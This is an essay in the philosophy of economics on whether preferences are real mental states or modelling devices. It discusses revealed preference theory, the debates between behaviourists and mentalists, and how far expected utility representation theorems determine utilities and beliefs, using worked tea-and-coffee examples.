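# Are Preferences Real or Only a Way of Modelling Agents?

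## Attributing a preference, and what a stronger claim would add

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option or outcome over another. Economists attribute preferences to consumers and firms to predict what they will buy and sell. Psychologists study how people form preferences, and moral philosophers ask whether a person's life goes better when she gets what she prefers. Researchers have also fitted models of preference to the behaviour of rats and pigeons. There is much less agreement about whether a preference is a state of mind, a regularity in behaviour, or only a convenient way of describing an agent.

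Preference became a fundamental notion in economics around 1900. Until then, most economists had explained choice by pleasure, and preferring one thing to another meant getting more pleasure from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that economists should use only rankings. This meant economics no longer depended on a doubtful psychology, but it left unclear what in a person the ranking was based on.

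### What an observer does in saying "she prefers tea"

Suppose Anna works in an office with a kettle and a coffee machine. Over twenty mornings a colleague sees her take tea seventeen times and coffee three times, and he concludes that she prefers tea. His conclusion is partly a summary of the twenty observations that leaves out the three exceptions. It is also a prediction about situations he has not observed, since he now expects Anna to ask for tea on an aeroplane.

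He can also use the preference to explain what she does, if he adds something about her beliefs. Anna had coffee on three mornings because she thought the tea had run out, though she still preferred tea. Philosophers call this belief-desire explanation, which explains an action by something the agent wants together with a belief about how to get it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a person who drinks from a mug because she desires coffee and believes the mug contains some. On the traditional view Thoma describes, the desire and the belief cause the action and are also the person's reasons for it, so an observer who learns them sees the point of what she did.

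Economic theory puts the same kind of explanation into a formal shape. Write A ≻ B for "the agent prefers A to B", A ~ B for "the agent is indifferent between them", and A ≽ B for "one or the other of these holds". Theorists usually impose two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, ranks tea at least as high as water.

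When an agent's ranking of a finite set of options meets both conditions, an observer can represent it with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. If Anna ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 7 and −4, because they represent only the order of her preferences and do not measure pleasure.

Real people meet the two conditions imperfectly. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and nothing obliges her to have a view. Transitivity fails in a well-known case about a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between every such pair and still prefer the first cup to the thousandth. It would be odd to conclude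 that she has no preferences about sugar. A person can have preferences without being the idealised agent that the conditions describe.

Beliefs enter the formal theory as probabilities. Suppose Anna has coffee at hand, but the only tea is in a canteen that may be shut, and she will go without a drink if she walks there and finds it closed. Her utilities are 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for no drink. If p is the probability she assigns to the canteen being open, the expected utility of the walk (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Coffee gives her 0.6 for certain, so she walks if p is above 0.6. At p = 0.5 she takes coffee, although she prefers tea. Coffee's utility of 0.6 therefore does more than rank it between tea and no drink. It also means that Anna is indifferent between a certain coffee and a 60 per cent chance of tea.

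Theorists disagree about whether preference or utility is more basic. The philosopher Wedgwood uses "utility function" to mean a measure of how strongly an agent prefers some prospects to others. He contrasts this usage with fellow philosopher Lara Buchak's suggestion that utility might correspond to a "real mental state" which preferences only help an observer to discover. The 0.6 could then be a fact about Anna from which her rankings follow, whereas on Wedgwood's usage it is a way of recording them.

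### Preferences, desires, likings and values

A desire can concern a single thing, whereas a preference always compares two. If Anna wants both tea and coffee, that does not settle which she would choose over the other. She may also prefer a filling today to an extraction next month while wanting neither. Whether the mind itself works with desires or with comparisons is a separate question. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle it. He leans towards comparisons because they make some observed patterns of decision easier to explain.

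A liking is a feeling, and it may be only one of the things that go into a preference. Anna might enjoy the taste of coffee more and still prefer tea, because coffee keeps her awake. In the literature, preferring coffee in some respect, such as taste, is a partial preference, and preferring tea all things considered is a total preference. The theory of choice mostly needs total preferences, since a ranking by taste alone would wrongly predict that Anna chooses coffee.

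Preferences also differ from judgments of moral value. A preference always belongs to some agent, whereas the claim that one outcome is morally better than another is not tied to any particular agent. Anna may accept that it would be morally better if the office bought only fair-trade coffee and yet, when the bill arrives, prefer that it did not. The two are easy to confuse because "better than" and "prefers" follow the same formal rules, such as asymmetry (if A ranks above B, then B does not rank above A), and logicians use the same symbols for both.

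"Value" and "preference" are interchangeable only when a sentence like "Anna values tea above coffee" reports her own overall ranking of the two options. The words differ in meaning when "value" refers to a principle she holds (such as honesty), to what is good for her, or to what is good without qualification.

### What successful prediction shows

The colleague who attributes a preference to Anna is usually right about her drink. He may be using a modelling device, a construct that predicts or summarises behaviour with no claim that anything in Anna corresponds to it. Realism about preferences is the stronger view that "Anna prefers tea" is true or false because of facts that do not depend on anyone's choice to model her that way. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, ask the closely related question of whether preferences in economics are re-descriptions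 of behaviour or real phenomena on a par with electrons. They warn against settling this question on the ground that choices are all anyone observes. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and other remains to go on, but their theories are about how people lived.

Temperature is real, even though it summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules in one number. In a dilute gas it is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy, thermometers built on different principles give matching readings, and a difference in temperature explains why heat flows from one body to another. People measured temperature successfully long before they knew what it consisted of. Preferences could likewise be real even though each summarises many smaller facts and nobody can yet say what those facts are.

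It is harder to say whether a centre of gravity is real. The Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, and the resultant force acts through a single point, but there need be nothing special at that point (a ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole). The philosopher Dennett (1991) reports in *Real Patterns* that critics attacked his earlier comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity from both sides. Peter Smith thought such points were obviously useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real. Dennett adds another point, the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as abstract but has no use. Abstract objects are easy to define, so if centres of gravity deserve to be taken more seriously than lost-sock centres, it is because they help physicists represent real forces. A preference might have that intermediate status, as an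 abstraction that has no location in Anna's head but still captures something true about her.

The third comparison is with an angry storm god. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, recalls that people once explained the wind by anger and the sea by fury, and meant it literally. Fishermen who believed that a god grew angry every autumn, and therefore stayed ashore, would make good predictions and keep their boats safe. Their predictions would succeed because storms are seasonal, even though no god is angry.

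Dennett is right that prediction succeeds only where there is some order in the world to exploit, and this includes the fishermen's case. But successful prediction guarantees only that there is a pattern, not that the predictor has described its source correctly. The order in Anna's mornings might come from a ranking of drinks, from habit, or from the kettle being nearer her desk. The colleague could learn more by moving the kettle, or by checking whether what Anna says, what she orders elsewhere and how far she will walk for tea all indicate the same preference, as different thermometers indicate the same temperature. Agreement would count against the kettle explanation, but it would not yet show whether the preference resembles a temperature or a centre of gravity.

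### Four questions for any stronger account

The same choices can fit more than one attribution of preference. Anna's choices on twenty mornings fit both a preference for tea over coffee and a preference for less caffeine over more. Offering her decaffeinated coffee might help distinguish the two. Other differences seem to be only differences of scale, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities of 100, 60 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and few economists would ask which set is the true one. Attributions also differ in how specifically they describe what is preferred. Thoma contrasts the ordinary desire to drink some coffee with the objects of preference in decision theory, which are more like drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. A realist has to explain which of these differences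 correspond to anything in the agent.

*Do preferences explain choices, or only redescribe them?* Thoma distinguishes two readings. On the mentalist reading, to say that Anna prefers tea to coffee is to attribute a mental state to her: she likes tea more, desires it more strongly or judges it better all things considered. On the behavioural reading, it means roughly that she does or would choose tea over coffee. On this second reading, "She took tea because she preferred it" can place her choice in a wider pattern, but it doesn't identify a cause. The behavioural reading is still attractive because people choose from habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and a theory that doesn't specify causes can cover all of these, as well as the choices of pigeons.

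*Can the agent and the observer be mistaken?* Observers do seem able to be mistaken. In an example from the philosopher Guala's *Preferences* (2019), Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent also goes to Bella Napoli, but because he prefers it. An observer who judged by the choice alone would wrongly attribute the same preference to both men. Whether agents can be mistaken about their own preferences is more contentious. Anna might sincerely report that she prefers coffee, yet take tea whenever she has both in front of her. If sincere reports determine what she prefers, she cannot be wrong, but if choices determine it, her colleague may know her preference better than she does. Churchland holds that introspection has no special authority, because people describe their inner states with learned concepts that may belong to a false theory.

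*Does a preference give anyone a reason to act?* Anna's preference for tea seems to give her a reason to fill the kettle, and perhaps gives a host a reason to buy some, whereas a room's temperature alone gives no one a reason to open a window. If the preference were only part of her colleague's model, it would be hard to see why the host should care. Yet realism alone does not supply the reason, because a real preference may rest on a mistake, such as a false belief that the coffee is stale. Whether satisfying preferences makes people better off is still disputed. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) supports a version of that idea that several prominent authors have rejected.

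The main answers to the question of what Anna's colleague attributes to her are as follows.

- A preference is a pattern in actual or hypothetical choices, as revealed preference theory holds, a view that Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds still powerful among economists despite philosophers' criticism.
- A preference is a modelling device, and there is no further fact about the agent for the model to get right.
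- To have a preference is to be an agent whose best overall interpretation includes it, a view related to Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as rational.
- A preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, as Guala proposes, or an inner state that plays a certain causal role.
- A preference is a quantity that the brain computes when it compares options.
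- A preference is a judgement or commitment about what to choose, which the agent reaches in deliberation.
- Preference, at least in economics, needs no explicit definition of the kind these answers offer, as Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, maintains.

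## Preferences as patterns of choice

On the simplest account, the preference that Anna's colleague attributes to her is just a pattern in her choices. Saying that she prefers tea means only that she takes tea, or would take it, when she could have coffee. This account, called revealed preference theory, grew out of an attempt to remove psychology from the economics of consumer demand.

### Samuelson's programme

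By the 1930s many economists had replaced pleasure with rankings, as Pareto had urged. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, explains that the psychology they wanted to remove relied on introspection, which scientists no longer counted as observation. The American economist Paul Samuelson thought they had not gone far enough, since a ranking in the consumer's head is no easier to observe than her pleasure. In a 1938 paper he complained that even the latest theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and set out to derive the theory of demand from conditions on purchases alone.

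Samuelson's main condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a consumer buys bundle B when she could have afforded bundle C, she must buy C only when she cannot afford B.

Suppose Anna shops once a month. Basket B contains three packets of tea and one of coffee, and basket C contains one packet of tea and two of coffee. In January tea costs £2 and coffee £3, so B costs £9 (3 × £2 + 1 × £3) and C costs £8 (1 × £2 + 2 × £3). Anna buys B. She could have had C and £1 change, so her purchase reveals a preference for B over C.

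In February tea rises to £5 while coffee stays at £3. B now costs £18 and C £11, and Anna, who has £11 to spend, buys C. Her purchases are consistent, because she could not have afforded B. Suppose instead that tea had stayed at £2, coffee had risen to £5, and Anna had £12 to spend. B would then cost £11 and C £12. If she bought C at those prices, she would break the axiom, because she would be paying more for C than for B after turning C down in January, when it was the cheaper basket. An economist can check this from till receipts, but must assume that Anna's tastes have not changed, because a new liking for coffee could produce the same receipts as inconsistent choices.

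In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to rule out cycles through any number of bundles, and showed that the restrictions on demand then match those of utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of purchases. Samuelson had wanted to eliminate utility, but, as Beck observes, the research he started gave economists tools for deriving it. They now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict other choices. According to Blundell's *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?* (2005), these methods provide a powerful test of consumers' rationality and tight bounds on how demand responds to changes in prices and taxes.

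### Reasons for stopping at the model

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for modelling choices without asking what mental processes produce them. His example is an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the geometry of the table and could solve the equations of motion in his head. He may know no mathematics, but the equations still predict his shots, because a player who regularly missed the calculated shots would not be an expert. Friedman thought that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. On this view, the fact that Anna never consults a ranking of baskets is no objection to a model of her shopping.

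Friedman's argument does not show that preferences *are* patterns of choice. An economist can accept it without having a view on what goes on inside Anna, just as a physicist can predict the billiard player's shots without a theory of how the player aims.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), a reply to colleagues who hoped to test economic theory with evidence from the brain. They argued that such evidence cannot refute an economic model, because the model makes no assumptions about the brain. On their reading, economists who describe someone as maximising utility mean only that her choices fit a certain pattern. If a scan showed Anna's brain responding more strongly to coffee, that would not refute a model that had correctly predicted she would buy tea.

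Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) makes a more modest case, which is also the most persuasive modern one. Thoma defends leaving psychology in a "black box", which means modelling what people choose without taking a position on how they come to choose it. Psychologists disagree about those processes, so an economist who takes no side makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The theory also applies to any consistent chooser, whatever process produces its choices.

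Beck replies that functionalists can have the same advantages. They identify a mental state by its causal role, so they too can leave open what fills the role. Hausman (2023) makes a similar reply for his own mentalist view in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, but he admits that if preferences are mental states of the kind people have, his theory does not extend to committees or robots, whereas a theory of choice behaviour does. Generality is therefore a reason to prefer the behavioural view to Hausman's, but not a reason to prefer it to functionalism.

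### Three claims under one name

Beck distinguishes three things that people mean by revealed preference theory:

- a research programme, which looks for the conditions under which choices fit a utility function and for ways to derive the function;
- a limit on evidence, according to which economists should consider only what people choose;
- a thesis about what preferences are, namely patterns in choice and nothing more.

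Someone can accept the programme and reject the other two. In *The roles and import of revealed preference theory*, Cozic (2025) holds that the main achievement of the theory's theorems is to characterise models of choice in terms of behaviour and to identify the ingredients of those models from behaviour. Both results would be useful even if preferences were states of mind.

The limit on evidence is hard to defend by itself. If preferences are mental states, then what people say about them, and perhaps what happens in their brains, ought to count as evidence. The limit makes more sense if preferences are only patterns in choice, so the dispute is mostly about the third claim.

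That claim concerns only what economists mean by "preference". An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it more. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016), Clarke argues that economists' statements about preference are shorthand for statements about choice, and that one can believe this without accepting the more doubtful positivist doctrines that often go with it. If "preference" is a technical term, the claim can be challenged by showing that economists use the word differently when they do economics, but not by pointing out that other people do. Hausman allows economists to define the word however they like, provided that the definition matches their practice. The standard objections are meant to show that defining preference as choice does not match it.

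### The argument from belief

In Guala's example, two diners, Tony and Vincent, both choose the restaurant Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. If preferences were just patterns of choice, the same choice should reveal the same preference. An observer who overlooked Tony's belief would also make bad predictions, because Tony will go to Vesuvio once he hears it is open.

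The formal theory has the same structure. In the canteen example, Anna took coffee although she preferred tea, because her choice depended on both her utilities and her probabilities. This difficulty does not arise in Samuelson's theory of the consumer because, as Beck notes, models of consumer choice usually assume that people know everything relevant about the goods on offer.

Saying that beliefs are also patterns in behaviour does not help, because Tony's behaviour fits two combinations of preference and belief equally well. He may prefer Vesuvio but believe it is closed, or he may prefer Bella Napoli and believe both are open. Asking him does not solve the problem either, because, as Hausman points out, the words "I believe that" are evidence of a belief only if the speaker wants to tell the truth.

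Thoma accepts that economists need to refer to an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. She proposes two rules, which Beck quotes. The description should be consistent with what the agent believes about the options. It should also include any feature that affects her choices, meaning that she would sometimes choose differently if she believed it was absent. An economist who follows these rules will say that Tony chose from a list that did not include Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't show how he ranks the two restaurants. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" because it refers to people's beliefs but not their motivations.

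Hausman finds the result awkward because Vincent and Tony have made different choices, yet nobody could tell this by watching them. Both chose to eat at Bella Napoli, but only Vincent could have eaten at Vesuvio instead. Hausman also argues that economists can find out what Tony believes only by assuming something about what he wants, in the ordinary mental sense. He concedes that Thoma can reply that economists may not need their own theory of how to attribute beliefs.

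Beck objects to the rule about features. If the presence of milk would change whether Anna takes tea, the obvious explanation is that she cares about milk. An economist who follows Thoma's rule would then look for the same information as an openly mentalist economist, and would merely avoid the word "preference" when describing it.

This objection seems weaker than Beck takes it to be. Whether Anna would choose differently without milk is a question about her choices and beliefs, which an economist could answer by experiment without any view about what moves her. Beck is right that her caring about milk explains the result, but a behaviourist can use the result without explaining it. The objection therefore doesn't refute Thoma's position, although that position differs noticeably from Samuelson's because it makes the options themselves depend on what goes on in people's minds.

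### Outcomes that nobody can choose

Game theorists need people to have preferences about things they never get to choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Beck uses as an example, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating while the other defects. This ranking explains why both defect, since each does better by defecting whatever the other does. But neither player can ever choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, because she chooses only her own action and the outcome depends on both players' actions.

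Hausman describes a game in which the first player's move determines which outcomes the second can choose from. To decide on her move, the first player has to know how she ranks those outcomes. If preferences were only patterns in her own choices, she would have no such ranking, because the second player chooses among the outcomes. Similarly, how a person votes depends on whom she wants to win, though she does not choose the winner. The economists Rubinstein and Salant (2008) also note, in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, that mental preferences can concern outcomes a player does not fully control, or what someone would do if he became emperor of Rome.

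A behaviourist can answer that the relevant choices are hypothetical. The player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection if she *would* choose it, given the chance. Thoma's definition covers what an agent "does or would choose", so it allows this answer, but Hausman argues that neither actual nor hypothetical choice can define preference.

One way to define preferences is by actual choices. Hausman, however, has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it when these were the only two options, he does not prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, he prefers toast to bran flakes and, by the same reasoning, bran flakes to toast. Neither definition captures his taste in breakfasts.

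Hausman says that hypothetical choices are predictions, not choices. Anyone who predicts that someone would take the toast must attribute to that person a current disposition to take it if they believed they faced the choice. Some dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, are not mental, but Hausman claims that a disposition to choose that depends on a hypothetical belief is already a mental preference.

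Someone may be disposed to faint when she believes she is bleeding, but this disposition is hardly an attitude she takes towards anything. So Hausman's last step needs a further premise, that only a mental state can combine with a belief to produce a choice. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, suggests that this premise may be objectionably a priori, and that what counts as mental should depend on what science finds. Hausman does succeed against anyone who hoped to keep the mind out of economics altogether, because the disposition depends on a belief even if it is not itself mental.

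### The argument from causation

Economists often explain people's choices by their preferences. If preferring tea is the same thing as choosing it, then "Anna chose tea because she preferred it" means that she chose tea because she chose tea. Nothing can cause itself, so the explanation fails. Hausman adds that every question about why someone chose an option would have the same trivial answer, that they preferred it to the alternatives.

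Some behaviourists accept the conclusion. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Vredenburgh quotes, calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to think that his character Pandora chooses one option over another because its utility is higher. He also denies that she chooses it because she prefers it. In his view, we say she prefers it because she chooses it.

In an earlier paper, *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), Vredenburgh argued that the objection rests on the wrong theory of explanation. On a unificationist theory, scientists explain something by fitting it into a pattern that also covers many other things. The economist Ian Little had made a similar suggestion in 1949, in a passage that Thoma quotes. He wrote that a map of England does explain the terrain, even though the mapmaker drew it from the terrain alone. A map is useful to someone who is lost, but she cannot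 learn from it why there are hills, and economists who offer causal explanations are trying to answer that kind of question.

Vredenburgh (2023) argues that behavioural preferences can be causes. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation. In her version, dogs and cats live on a grid, one to a square. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 stays put if at least 40 per cent of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this threshold. When the two groups are about equal in size and have the same threshold, they stay mixed if the threshold is below one third and become segregated if it is above. A change in the threshold would change the outcome, and on a counterfactual theory of causation that is enough to make the threshold a cause, even though the model contains nothing about what dogs think of cats.

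She thinks such explanations can even be better than psychological ones, and describes three situations in which this may happen:

- Different states of mind lead to the same behaviour. One resident may move out of racism, while another would like a mixed neighbourhood as long as at least 40 per cent of the neighbours belong to his own group. The pattern of segregation is the same either way.
- The behaviour depends on agent and surroundings together in a way that researchers cannot separate, as in some models of financial markets.
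- The surroundings leave the agent little choice. A firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers are like.

She illustrates the last two with Herbert Simon's description of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated only because the sand is uneven.

These examples mostly concern what large numbers of agents do. Vredenburgh accepts that psychology often explains an individual's choice better, and the original objection still seems to apply to such choices. A dog's threshold helps explain why the whole grid becomes segregated, but it does much less to explain why that dog moved, because having the threshold just means moving in those circumstances.

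Beck's paper contains an argument against the causal defence, though it is a reply to her earlier paper. According to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if Anna prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss that gives her tea on heads and nothing on tails to the same toss for coffee. A behaviourist might say that her choice of tea causes her choice of the toss for tea. Beck asks us to imagine changing only the first choice, for instance by guiding Anna's hand to the coffee. Whatever made her reach for the tea would be unchanged, so she would still choose the toss for tea. To change both choices, one would have to change what produces them.

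This is convincing for single choices, but Vredenburgh's thresholds are dispositions, and changing someone's disposition is different from guiding her hand. Beck also asks how a behaviourist who takes this line would differ from a functionalist. The question is hard because Vredenburgh's own examples of how to change a threshold include rewarding the agent, implanting a new belief and implanting a desire. Vredenburgh replies that functionalists end up attributing minds to things that do not seem to have them, and that a disposition like the ant's depends partly on the beach. This may show that the disposition is not always psychological, but it does not show that it is only a pattern in choices, because rewards and implanted beliefs affect an agent's choices by first changing the agent.

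Beck considers another way to keep causes in the theory, which he connects with both Clarke and Vredenburgh. On this view, the *context* causes the choice, and a preference is just a rule about which choice follows in which context. He tests this on another of Guala's stories, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a Christmas fair. Tony gives nothing because he expects nobody else to give, and he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a reason to think that he would contribute if others did, even before anyone has seen him do so. A mentalist can explain why, since regret is a sign of what he wants. A behaviourist could perhaps rely on having noticed that people who express regret tend to give later, but she could not explain why they do.

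### Fine and coarse descriptions

Thoma also argues against mentalism, the view defended by Dietrich and List that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. Her argument depends on how much detail goes into the description of an option. In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. He has a good everyday explanation, which is that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

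If he tries to model this in decision theory with only two options, "coffee" and "tea", her preferences look inconsistent. He can't call her indifferent, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted and she had to look for it. So he has to describe the options in more detail, as coffee with an important meeting ahead, coffee without one, and so on. To cover other mornings, he may need to add how much milk is left and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

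Thoma argues that people seldom have attitudes towards anything as specific as coffee on days without meetings. Someone who has coffee on such a day does so because she likes the taste, and she need not have formed a view about that specific option. Coarser desires, for the taste of coffee or for steady nerves, explain her behaviour, but these are not what decision theorists call preferences. Thoma concludes that it is better to treat preferences in the decision theorists' sense as a record of choices, from which an observer can work out the coarser desires.

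Hausman agrees that everyday preferences are coarse but does not think this supports behaviourism. The theory idealises, and its users need to add only as much detail as the case requires. He adds that choices are no more fine-grained than desires. Thoma only drank coffee one day and tea the next, and a theorist who had recorded her choices for months might still be surprised when she had tea because of a sore throat.

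Beck replies instead that a functionalist does not have to identify preferences with everyday desires, and can let economic theory determine their causal role. The preference could then be the whole process that leads Thoma to choose coffee on most days and tea before a meeting, whether or not she is conscious of all of it. Thoma anticipates this and objects that it explains nothing, since it only says that she chose coffee because something in her made her choose it. Beck accepts that this is a thin explanation of one choice, but thinks that mentalists of every kind can only give thin explanations of single choices. A utility function that covers many choices is more informative, because it rules out any process that could have produced only some of them.

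Beck imagines someone who has watched Thoma only on days without meetings. A utility function on which coffee always beats tea would fit everything this observer had seen, but it would be wrong about the process behind her choices. Beck takes this as a point in favour of functionalism. However, a behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can agree that the function is wrong, because Thoma would choose tea if she had a meeting. The example is a problem only for behaviourists who restrict themselves to actual choices. Those who count hypothetical choices still have to explain what makes it true, on a morning with no meeting, that Thoma would choose tea if she had one, and her past choices are not enough to settle that.

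## What a utility function that fits someone's choices proves

Suppose Anna's colleague learned every choice she would make, including choices between gambles, and found a utility function that fitted them all. Representation theorems give conditions under which he can expect to find one. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, an observer can describe the agent as maximising a utility function, or its expected value. These theorems assume that the agent has a preference ranking, so they cannot show that Anna has preferences. They might show how strong her preferences are and what she believes, but only if no other model fits her choices equally well.

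### From a ranking to a scale

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a theorem of this kind in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern produced the best-known one in the 1940s. Theirs is about lotteries, which yield each outcome with a known probability. Modern textbooks usually state it with four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions already described for drinks, now applied to lotteries. The others are:

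- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence, which already appeared with Anna's coin tosses: L ≽ M if and only if the agent also weakly prefers a given chance of L, with N otherwise, to the same chance of M, with N otherwise. The chance of N is there either way, so it should make no difference.

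The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey these axioms if and only if some utility function ranks lotteries by expected utility in the same order as the agent does.

Anna's drinks show how the proof works. Tea again has a utility of 1 and no drink a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of tea is exactly as good to her as a certain coffee. That chance is 0.6, which is coffee's utility. A lottery might give her a 20 per cent chance of tea, a 50 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of no drink. By independence, she would not mind replacing the coffee with a 60 per cent chance of tea. Her total chance of tea would then be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery over the three outcomes is equivalent in this way to some chance of tea, and she prefers the lottery with the greater equivalent chance.

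The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying all three utilities by 100 and adding 7 gives 107 for tea, 67 for coffee and 7 for no drink, and the 60/40 lottery still matches the coffee, since 0.6 × 107 + 0.4 × 7 = 67. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any two utility functions that represent Anna's preferences in this way differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. In all of them, the difference in utility between coffee and tea is two thirds of the difference between no drink and coffee (0.4 against 0.6, or 40 against 60). Squaring the original utilities would preserve the order of the drinks but reduce coffee to 0.36, and the model would wrongly predict that Anna would give up a guaranteed coffee for a 50 per cent chance of tea.

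### Other models of the same choices

The theorem shows that Anna chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility. Its uniqueness result covers only models that use the expected utility rule, and an observer who uses a different rule can fit the same choices with quite different numbers.

For instance, he could replace each utility u with e^u and rank lotteries by a probability-weighted geometric mean. He computes this by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The table compares the two models on Anna's drinks and on her walk to the canteen.

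| Model | Tea | Coffee | No drink | Walk, canteen 50% likely to be open | Walk, 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities, ordinary average | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| e to the power u, geometric mean | 2.72 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.01 |

Both models predict that Anna takes the coffee at 50 per cent and walks at 70 per cent. Their predictions match for every other lottery too, because the geometric mean always equals e raised to the power of the expected utility, so a lottery with a higher expected utility also has a higher geometric mean. But the step from coffee to tea is larger than the step from nothing to coffee in the geometric model (0.90 against 0.82) and smaller in the ordinary model.

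An observer can also fit the same choices with different probabilities by adjusting the utilities to compensate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. Suppose a café sells vouchers for drinks that depend on the weather. In one model, Anna assigns rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and has her usual utilities of 1 for tea and 0.6 for coffee. In another, she assigns rain 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, but all her utilities are multiplied by 0.625 when it rains and by 2.5 when it is dry. A voucher for tea only in the rain is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first model and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 in the second. A voucher for coffee in any weather is worth 0.6 in the first and 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6 in the second.

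The same holds for every voucher, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. Either Anna thinks rain as likely as not and cares equally about drinks in all weathers, or she thinks rain four times as likely as dry weather and cares four times as much about drinks when it is dry. Watching her react to a forecast does not help. If the forecast doubles the odds of rain, they go from 1:1 to 2:1 in one model and from 4:1 to 8:1 in the other, and the predicted choices still agree. (Observers who split behaviour into preferences and a planner that acts on them face a similar trade-off.)

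Many utilities are state-dependent, meaning that they vary with the state of the world. Most people, for example, want an umbrella more when it rains. The usual remedy is to include the weather in the outcome, so that "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in the dry" are different outcomes. But Savage's theorem requires an act for every way of assigning outcomes to states, including one that yields an umbrella in the rain on a dry day. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, points out that this requirement becomes less plausible as outcomes are divided more finely. The requirement is quite plausible for someone who cares about only two or three things, but most people care about many more.

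### Which rivals are really different

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, used a rival model to question whether degrees of belief are real. In his example, each probability p becomes 9p + 1, so belief runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. To value an act, the observer multiplies each outcome's utility by the degree of belief in it, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. When the canteen is as likely to be open as shut, Anna's walk is worth 5.5 × 1 − 1 = 4.5 and a guaranteed coffee is worth 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4. Both values are nine times the usual expected utilities, so the model predicts the same choice, although its degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

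Zynda suggested that only what such rival models have in common is real. Philosophers have usually taken this to mean that Anna may really find rain more likely than snow, but that "twice as likely" comes only from the notation. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that an ordering alone cannot explain what people do. Someone choosing which claim to stake a prize on would immediately pick 2 + 2 = 4 over George W. Bush being an alien, but might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that the difference in confidence is much larger in the first case. The vouchers raise a further difficulty. One model makes rain more likely than dry weather and the other does not, so if only what *all* the rivals share is real, even the ordering is not real.

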